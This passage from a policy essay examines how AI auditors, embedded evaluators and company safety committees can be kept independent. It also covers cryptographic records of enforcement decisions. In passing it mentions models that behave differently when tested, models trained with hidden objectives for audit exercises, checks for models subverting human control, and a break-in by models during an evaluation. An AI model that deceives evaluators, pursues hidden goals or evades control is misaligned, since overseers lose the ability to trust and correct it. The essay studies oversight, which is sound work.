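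Under the original version, developers that choose to participate can use their verification as evidence if someone sues them over an injury or property damage. They cannot use it against the attorney general or a state agency. They also lose the benefit if they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction it required. This gives developers a reason to participate, but also makes a lenient verifier's approval more valuable.

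Each applicant proposes which risks it will verify, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The department then settles the scope and minimum standards in an agreement with each verifier. Five approved verifiers could each define acceptable risk differently, and a developer could choose the verifier whose definition is easiest to meet. Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes the IVO model, overstates the state's role when it describes the pilot as checking AI products against safety standards set by the state.

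The department can suspend or revoke a verifier's approval if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if a verified model causes harm that exposes a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. An evaluation is due by the end of 2028, 18 months after the pilot's original start date. That may be long enough to find out whether developers want verification, but it is probably too short to show whether verification prevents harm.

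Virginia considered a fuller licensing scheme. A February 2026 version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have let the state's technology agency license IVOs that could show they were independent of the AI industry. IVOs would have had to disclose their funding, and their licence fees would have paid for audits of the IVOs. Members of the council advising the agency could not have owned shares in AI companies and would have had to wait a year before working for one.

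The bill required the agency to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified caused the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent, though the agency could allow time to fix the problem. This would punish careless verifiers severely, but it would also punish careful ones that were unlucky, and it would take effect only after someone was hurt.

Virginia's legislators reduced the plan to a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether licensing is feasible and whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" of risk exist.

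| | Illinois (law) | Connecticut (pilot, original version) | Virginia (licensing bill, dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have to use an auditor? | Yes, if it is large | No | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Developer | Developer, from up to five approved firms | Developer, from licensed firms |
| Who pays? | Developer, regardless of the result | Not specified | Not specified, but verifiers disclose their funding |
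| Does the state license auditors? | No | The state approves them and can revoke approval | Yes, and it must revoke licences on certain grounds |
| What access does the auditor get? | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Each verifier sets out its own process | Verifier withdraws approval if the developer does not cooperate with monitoring |
| Does the state check the auditor's work? | No regular checks | Annual report and data sharing | Audits of verifiers, paid for by fees |
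| Does passing help in court? | No special protection | Evidence in some private lawsuits | No special protection |

In all three, the developer picks the auditor. Licensing would give an auditor more to lose, but in all three the auditor would still gain from keeping the developer happy.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two members of Congress of different parties, would probably have the same weakness. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee IVOs, and large developers would hire them to perform audits. The draft could also affect Illinois, because the state can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal audit and reporting rules are at least equivalent.

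California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have gone further than Connecticut by giving developers of certified models some protection from injury lawsuits. It had not become law when Connecticut's legislature approved the replacement pilot in 2026. Fathom called Connecticut the second state, after Virginia, to advance the IVO model through legislation.

Some of the companies that auditors would examine support independent verification in principle. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those converging on it, but acknowledges that its design is still under debate. A developer gives up little by supporting verification if it can choose and replace the verifier. It would show much stronger support by agreeing to accept an auditor it had not chosen and to let that auditor send an unredacted report to the government. Allowing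 evaluators to work inside its laboratories does not show that it would agree to either, since it may have selected them too.

If a law required random assignment, there might be very few auditors to assign. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects a small pool at first, because financial auditors often lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers often lack auditing experience or independence. With only three or four qualified firms, a developer could guess which one it would get, but random assignment would still prevent it from dismissing that firm. The regulator could assign each auditor for two or three years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for fields where learning a client's systems is expensive.

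### The case for regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and update them quickly enough. They say industry has the expertise, but the public has no control over how it regulates itself.

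Under one proposal, a government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the rules would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach the government's targets, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed. The government would need to know how to measure results, but not how to achieve them.

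Hadfield has endorsed the Connecticut pilot, but it differs from Hadfield and Clark's model in important ways. Participation is voluntary, so the developers most likely to fail can stay out. The verifiers also propose the targets, whereas the government would set them in Hadfield and Clark's model.

The main objection is that private regulators would compete by being lenient, since the companies they regulate are also their customers. Good evidence shows that this happens elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce and two colleagues studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that garages with more local competitors passed more vehicles. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed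 more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would withdraw a lenient regulator's licence. In the terms used above, the licence makes *L* large and the government's checks make *q* large. A good reputation can also be worth money. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's badly corrupted market, but this did not prevent widespread false reporting.

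How well a government can judge private verifiers by their results depends on how soon bad results become visible. If a verifier for self-driving cars were too lenient, accident figures might show it within a year or two. For an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a lenient verifier and a strict one might have identical records until a disaster. A government that looked only at results would have no reason before then to withdraw the lenient verifier's licence. For risks like these, it would also have to check the verifiers' tests.

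### Boeing's delegated certification

The US government relies heavily on private expertise to certify aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new design is safe, but for decades it has authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. This makes sense because the engineers who designed a new aircraft often know the most about it. Flying also became much safer during those decades.

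The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported directly to it. In 2005 the FAA introduced a new system, which Boeing adopted in 2009. Boeing then chose the engineers, and its managers supervised them. Boeing paid them under both systems. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

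The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and allowed it to operate at lower speeds, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

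A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found evidence of pressure on Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing's own employees checked its product, whereas Hadfield and Clark want separate, licensed firms to do the checking. Boeing's case therefore does not show that competing verifiers become lenient. A separate firm with several clients should find it easier to resist pressure from one of them, but a firm that got most of its revenue from one developer might be in a similar position to Boeing's engineers.

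The crashes are stronger evidence against the claim that a government can leave the technical details to others. The FAA had to know that MCAS had changed before it could ask whether the safety analysis was still valid. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if a developer gave a model new tools after an audit and nobody on the regulator's staff understood why that mattered.

The FAA's response also shows how hard it can be to carry out a threat of revocation. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it began returning some of that work in September 2025. But it has never withdrawn all of Boeing's delegated authority, presumably in part because it lacks the staff to do the work itself. An AI regulator with only two or three competent verifiers might be just as reluctant to close one. It could more readily impose smaller penalties,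 such as a fine or a one-year ban on new clients.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people whom a large manufacturer selects to work on the FAA's behalf, and allowed it to penalise managers who interfere with them. The manufacturer now has less control over who does the checking, but it still pays their salaries.

### What AI audits cannot yet copy

Gujarat's back-checks worked because pollution is relatively easy to measure twice. The legal limit for particulate matter was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and everyone knew it before the audit began. The auditor and the back-checker used the same equipment and procedures at the same chimney, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence that something was wrong with the audit.

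AI auditors do not have an equivalent. A model's score on a dangerous task can depend on how the tester words the request, what tools the model gets and how many attempts it has. Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions if one is better at drawing out what the model can do. The developer may also update the model between the audit and the back-check.

The limits are also unsettled. OpenAI had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so it chose proxy measures. In Illinois, an auditor will compare the developer's conduct with a framework the developer wrote. In Connecticut, a verifier will propose its own limits.

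This makes it hard to punish auditors fairly. Suppose auditors shade 10 out of 100 reports, and the regulator repeats the tests behind all 100. The repeat tests flag half of the shaded reports, which is 5, and 10% of the 90 honest ones, which is 9. Most of the 14 flagged reports would be honest, so the regulator could not reasonably revoke an auditor's licence on that evidence.

The regulator could instead act only when two separate repeat tests both raise an alarm. If the errors in those tests are unrelated, this would catch 2 or 3 of the shaded reports and wrongly accuse about 1 honest auditor. But it would halve the chance of catching any given auditor who shades a report. In the earlier example with random assignment, the auditor's expected loss from being caught would fall from $2 million to $1 million, so shading would no longer leave the auditor worse off on average.

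A regulator can get more reliable evidence by checking narrower claims. It could require auditors to keep the exact version of the model available, along with every prompt, setting and result. A back-checker could then rerun the same tests to find out whether the auditor ran them and reported the results correctly. This would catch invented readings like Gujarat's, but not an auditor who deliberately chose easy tests. To detect easy tests, the regulator would need some tests of its own that neither the developer nor the auditor had seen.

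It could also plant a problem and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical paper that proposes this kind of check. The check would have been difficult in a factory, where someone would have had to release extra pollution. It is easier with AI, because a developer can train a copy of a model to have a hidden flaw and give the auditor that copy.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The team that could only send the model prompts and read its replies failed. The other three, which could also examine the model's internal workings and training data, succeeded. This is weak evidence about how much access an auditor needs, because only four teams took part. A regulator could run the same exercise with its licensed auditors before deciding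 what access to require.

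## Examiners and safety committees inside AI companies

An outside auditor often sees a model only when it is nearly finished, and sees what the developer chooses to show. Two other arrangements place oversight inside the company. Outside examiners can work in the developer's offices with some of the access its own staff have, and a committee or trust at board level can delay a release or replace the directors responsible for it. American developers have agreed to both arrangements, mostly without being legally required to.

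### The case for working inside

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models work against their developers' intentions, argues for giving external testers access inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). External testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

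An examiner inside the company can look at training records and ask engineers what worries them. A company can also grant this access in weeks, while a legislature may take years to require it. Apollo Research has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work, but the Hugging Face example is strong.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside examiners ongoing, employee-like access. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR had started to receive it. Anthropic's reason is that it cannot publish safety-relevant information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Examiners can see that information and publish their conclusions.

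Anthropic supplies the six-person team's equipment and workspace and can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. METR seems able to meet that standard. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator, is in a weaker position. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture, and said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. The two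 companies already had a partnership to sell Anthropic's models to businesses, so Accenture risks more than its evaluation fee if it writes a critical report.

METR published its first results under the new arrangement on 5 November, and they show both the benefits and the limits of inside access. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that a confidential version of that report was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a the possibility of exceeding two described as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a correction nobody outside the company could have made from the public version.

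METR also disagreed openly with Anthropic on a more important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR is independent in practice, although it did not have to tell Anthropic to stop anything.

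METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. In an earlier exercise that year, companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

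As with the Illinois audits, the unredacted report should go to a public authority, which could judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task and terms.

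The most detailed account is *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. It describes six weeks of work from early December on whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but provides computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

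OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because unreleased models are a large part of the reason for having examiners inside AI companies. The models in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, were running inside an OpenAI evaluation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

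In a longer assignment, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that a report cannot include what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Apollo Research can disclose a refusal to confirm. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company delay the use of information that examiners can get only by being there.

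METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, but it is awkward for a firm to independently assess a company that might later buy it.

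Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Judging by the published terms, Mowshowitz is right that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

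### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent because regulators place supervisors inside some large banks. The table compares American bank examiners with two of the new arrangements.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | The regulator | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff |
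| Who pays? | The regulator, partly from fees that banks must pay | METR raises its own funds; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
| What can they see? | All the bank's affairs, by law | Employee-like access | Selected models, tests and records |
| Who can redact or delay a report? | The regulator, which normally keeps reports confidential | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
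| Who can end the arrangement? | The bank cannot | Anthropic can stop granting access | It ends after six weeks unless both sides renew it |

The last row matters most. A bank that obstructs an examination commits a federal crime, and its regulator can order it to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. METR has none of these powers. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. METR instead has the right to publish, which bank examiners mostly lack. Publicity can be a sanction, but only if customers, investors or officials react.

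Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants with comparable ties would probably have to recuse themselves. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November, after the essay appeared. That disagreement weakens the charge that METR cannot criticise the company but does not affect the point about authority.

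Social ties could also push examiners towards alarm. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI.

Bank examiners, unlike examiners inside AI companies, also have settled accounting rules and capital requirements to check against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If that is right, publishing the evidence matters more than certifying compliance, and heavy redaction does more harm than it would in banking.

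### What happened at the New York Fed

Legal powers did not keep bank examiners independent in practice. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim reported in 2009 that the supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks.

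The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it placed at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and later alleged that her superiors had pressed for a different finding. The New York Fed fired her after seven months and said it did so only because of her performance. Courts rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds.

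Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and journalists broadcast parts of them in 2014. In one recording, after examiners had questioned Goldman about a deal with a Spanish bank, a colleague worried that the questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future. The examiners could have demanded the information by law, but they still thought they needed Goldman's goodwill. The recordings are direct evidence of that belief, though they do not prove that Segarra's finding was correct.

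METR and OpenAI's assessors need that goodwill far more, because they have no legal power. This dependence can matter even if nobody offers an examiner a job. Similarly, the prospect of a job did not seem to explain why state bank supervisors were more lenient than federal ones.

American bank regulators limit the problem with rules that an AI company or its evaluator could copy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally reassigns a large bank's lead examiner after five years. Federal law also bars a bank's senior examiners from taking a job there for a year after they leave the regulator. AI changes so quickly that two years at one company is probably long enough for an examiner. Someone who has never worked on site at the company should also review the draft report, and the evaluator should keep the versions from before and after that review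 so that a later reader can see whether a finding became milder and why.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Examiners can find a problem but cannot stop a release. At OpenAI, that power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, which the company's board created in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. Altman was a member but left in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

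At first the committee existed only because the board wanted it. In 2025, however, OpenAI needed the cooperation of two attorneys general. A nonprofit controlled the company, and OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charitable assets and could have challenged the plan in court. In October 2025 they let it go ahead in return for commitments, including these:

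- The committee remains part of the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend that board's meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
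- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- OpenAI gives notice before significant changes to its governance.

On paper, this power is stronger than any American regulator's power over AI releases. It covers how OpenAI develops models as well as when it releases them, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing.

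The committee's main weakness is how its members are appointed. The Foundation's board picks them, can replace them and fills its own vacancies. The commitments do not protect members from removal. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, so the committee's other members had to judge releases from a company they helped to run.

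Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee has ever used its strongest power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had, citing confidentiality. An annual count of the releases the committee reviewed, delayed or changed would reveal little confidential information and would let outsiders tell whether it never objects or settles its objections early.

A dispute in 2023 suggests how hard it could be to use such a power against the company's leaders. The nonprofit's board fired Altman that November, as it was legally entitled to do. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to fire him lost their seats. Committee members would certainly remember this, though a well-documented decision to delay one model might meet less resistance than the firing of a chief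 executive, which the board explained badly.

The new assessors give the committee information that does not come only from management. Transluce will send the committee an unredacted report and can take disputes over access directly to it. This arrangement is useful even if the public never sees the report, but it leaves the final decision to the committee rather than an outside authority.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

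Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, uses a different design. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the number they could elect was due to rise in stages from one director to a majority of the board. The trust also gets notice of certain major corporate actions. It cannot delay a release itself, so it would have to persuade the board or change the board's membership.

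Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They are not allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic, though the company pays them for their work. One-year terms make it easy to drop a poor trustee, but a trustee who annoys the others can also lose their seat within months.

The trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. These appointments are weak evidence of how the trust would act in a dispute with management. Removing a director over a release would be a much better test. Signal and Syntax reports that an April 2026 change to Anthropic's safety policy gave its "independent governance body", presumably the trust, a bigger role in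 outside reviews.

The trust's most important weakness is that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic designed this as a failsafe in case the trust works badly, and made the required majority rise as the trust gained power. The company's 2023 description did not give the percentages.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so the details of that rule now matter more. Suppose an override needs 80% of the votes and the holders of 25% do not vote, as is common among small shareholders. If the 80% is measured against all outstanding votes, nobody can override the trust, because only 75% are cast. If it is measured against votes cast, holders of 60% of all votes can override it. Extra votes attached to founders' shares would also change the result. Anyone judging the trust should look up these terms in the certificate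 of incorporation that a company must file with a public offering, then add up the votes each shareholder holds.

Once a company is listed, investors may also sell its shares within minutes of hearing that a release is delayed. The directors the trust elects would face this pressure, and they owe their legal duties to the company, not to the trust. However, a listed company must promptly report changes to its charter and departures from its board, so it would be difficult to weaken the trust quietly.

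### Which terms outsiders can enforce

The main objection to all of these arrangements is that the company can change them. How easily it can do so depends on who else has a legal right to object.

| Term | Who can enforce it? | How could the company escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's or Transluce's access | At most the evaluator, under its contract | End the arrangement or let it expire |
| OpenAI's committee and its power to halt a release | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Give notice of a change and hope they do not object |
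| Promises in a safety framework under SB 53 | California's attorney general | Rewrite the framework |
| The trust's right to elect directors | Anthropic and some long-standing shareholders | Win a supermajority of shareholders |
| Anthropic's statements to investors about the trust | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | Disclose the change |

The commitments to the attorneys general are the strongest of these for safety, because someone outside OpenAI can go to court over a breach. But an elected official must first find out about the breach and decide to act, and a confidential committee makes breaches hard to discover. Advance notice of a change is also weaker than a right to refuse it.

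SB 53 could also make a committee's approval binding, because the law requires OpenAI to follow its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If a developer's framework says that a committee must approve certain releases, skipping the approval could violate the law. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a violation also gives companies a reason to keep specific promises out of the document.

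Anthropic's shareholders have a limited power too. Under Delaware law, they can sue if directors fail to balance profit against a public benefit corporation's stated purpose. Investors normally need 2% of the shares to sue, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough, so the listing let far more people bring such a case. However, courts give directors wide discretion, and investors cannot sue under this law merely because a model was unsafe.

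A legislature could make inside examiners harder to remove without employing them. It could require a developer that has promised examiners access to file the contract with a regulator, give 90 days' notice before ending or narrowing it, and state its reasons. The examiner would send the regulator unredacted reports, including a final one if the company ends the work early. It would make sense to start with auditors required by law, as in Illinois. The EU AI Office is already closer to the approach used in banking, since it can appoint experts to evaluate an AI model and fine a developer that refuses them access.

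## Keeping records that outsiders can check

Secrecy about an investigation, such as the California attorney general's over GPT-5.3-Codex, can protect a case or hide a favour. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the enforcement body records who contacted it and what it did, and cannot secretly change those records later.

### What to publish

The records in this table would expose much of the pressure that companies and politicians can apply, but determined people can evade every one of these records.

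| Record | Interference it could reveal | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with companies, politicians and lobbyists, with dates, names and subjects | A developer's executives meet the body's leaders just before a case closes | Talk by phone or through a go-between |
| Directions and requests from ministers or a president | A minister asks for a fine to wait until trade talks end | Hint at a preference without making a request |
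| Recusals and declared interests | An official handles the case of a company that later hires them | Step aside on paper and advise colleagues informally |
| Funding sources, including free computing and equipment | The body cannot afford to lose one developer's support | Route the money through a foundation |
| Case openings and closures | A case ends without a decision after a call from the government | Never formally open a case |
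| Reasons for decisions, including staff recommendations that superiors overruled | The body treats two developers differently on similar evidence | Use stock phrases, or tell staff in advance what to recommend |
| Missed deadlines | A ministry slows enforcement by leaving posts empty | Restart the clock by asking the company for more information |

An enforcer's failure to open a case is probably the hardest failure to detect. The enforcer could give every complaint a number and every complainant a receipt, and publish within 90 days whether it opened a case. A group like the Midas Project could then prove that its complaint was still unanswered.

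Contact records are more reliable when both sides keep them. If a meeting appears in a developer's lobbying disclosures or a minister's diary but not in the body's own list, a journalist can ask why it is missing.

Missed deadlines matter most where a regulator's silence has legal effect. If Poland's KRiBSI is late with a binding opinion, the company gets one by default, and has in effect decided for itself what the law requires. A public list of these default opinions would show how often this happens.

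The US Food and Drug Administration is a useful example of how to publish the reasons for decisions. It had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025, and it publishes summaries of its decisions. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) gives it the highest of four ratings for accountability, partly because of those summaries and its database of adverse events, though the ratings are one person's judgment. An AI regulator's summary should at least state the threshold the regulator applied and how far the AI model was from it.

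### Sorting the sensitive records

A developer's safety case (the argument and evidence that a model is safe enough to release) can contain trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The enforcer therefore needs rules about who can see which parts, and when.

The enforcer can publish its funding, recusals, missed deadlines and most case closures straight away. It can do the same with general instructions from ministers, because they reveal nothing about any company's technology.

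Other records are harmful to publish only for a limited time. News of an investigation could lead a company to delete messages, and details of a security flaw are dangerous until the developer fixes it. Officials should give each of these records a publication date when they create it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) recounts a warning from Stephen Smith, an American magistrate judge, that courts often forget to unseal surveillance orders after the secrecy period ends. The body could avoid this by publishing records automatically on their dates unless an official extends the delay and publishes a reason.

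Some material may never be safe to publish, such as prompts that get a model to help with a biological weapon, or test questions the regulator wants to use again. The regulator should show this material only to a reviewer who has security clearance and no ties to the developer. A national audit office could appoint the reviewer, so that neither the regulator nor the developer chooses who checks the regulator's records. The reviewer would publish the number of files examined and how often the regulator's public summary was misleading.

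Some AI companies and researchers already sort information in a similar way. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises to publish summaries without sensitive details and provides for sharing results with its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the government. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no requirement in the policy for third parties to replicate the results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes shared databases of AI agent incidents that only vetted overseers and approved monitoring systems could access.

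Developers will try to move embarrassing material into the most secret category, and readers of a heavily redacted report, such as METR's report on Anthropic, cannot tell when this has happened. A regulator should make developers justify each redaction separately and let the cleared reviewer overrule them.

### Fixing a record without revealing it

A body that delays publishing a record could rewrite it in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment lets outsiders detect this. The commitment uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string.

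To commit to a record *m*, the body generates a long random value *r* and publishes

*c = H(r || m)*

where *H* is the hash function and || means joining the two pieces together. Later it publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can then calculate the hash and compare it with *c*. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares a commitment to a lockbox: nobody can read or change the message inside, and whoever has the key can open it in front of others.

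The random value prevents outsiders from guessing the record's contents. Without it, an outsider could hash a likely record, such as "no open case", and see whether the result matches. Putting 256 random bits in front creates far too many possibilities to try. The random value should always have the same length, so nobody can later dispute where it ends and the record begins.

A body could still refuse to open a commitment by claiming to have lost *r*. It should therefore give a sealed copy of *r* and *m* to the audit office on the day it commits. The body could also commit to both a strict and a lenient version of a decision, then open whichever one suited it. To prevent this, each commitment needs a public case number, and outsiders need to know how many commitments the body has made for each case.

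Even the existence of a commitment can reveal too much. Frankle and colleagues note that in an area with little crime, a judge's commitment to a surveillance order could alert a criminal gang. A regulator of ten developers could avoid this by posting one commitment per developer every week, or only 520 a year, whether or not it had opened a case. Outsiders could not tell whether a case was open until the regulator published the records, perhaps two years later. They would then learn when each case began and ended.

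### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The body also needs somewhere to post these commitments that it cannot edit unnoticed. A Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one, makes this possible. Here is one for seven entries:

```
                root
             /        \
           S            T
         /   \        /   \
       P      Q      R     L7
      / \    / \    / \
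    L1  L2  L3 L4  L5 L6
```

The body hashes each entry to get L1 to L7. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so the first pair gives P = *H*(L1 || L2). It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. It publishes a signed statement, called a checkpoint, containing the root and the number of entries. If the body later changes any entry, the root recomputed from the entries will no longer match the published one.

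*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the full definition, which puts one marker byte before an entry and a different one before a pair so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The calculations here leave out the markers.

An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose a complainant's receipt is entry 4. The complainant can calculate L4, and the body supplies L3, P and T. The complainant then calculates:

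1. Q = *H*(L3 || L4)
2. S = *H*(P || Q)
3. root = *H*(S || T)

If the result matches the published root, the complaint is in the log, and the complainant has confirmed this without seeing anyone else's entry. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of entries it can cover, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

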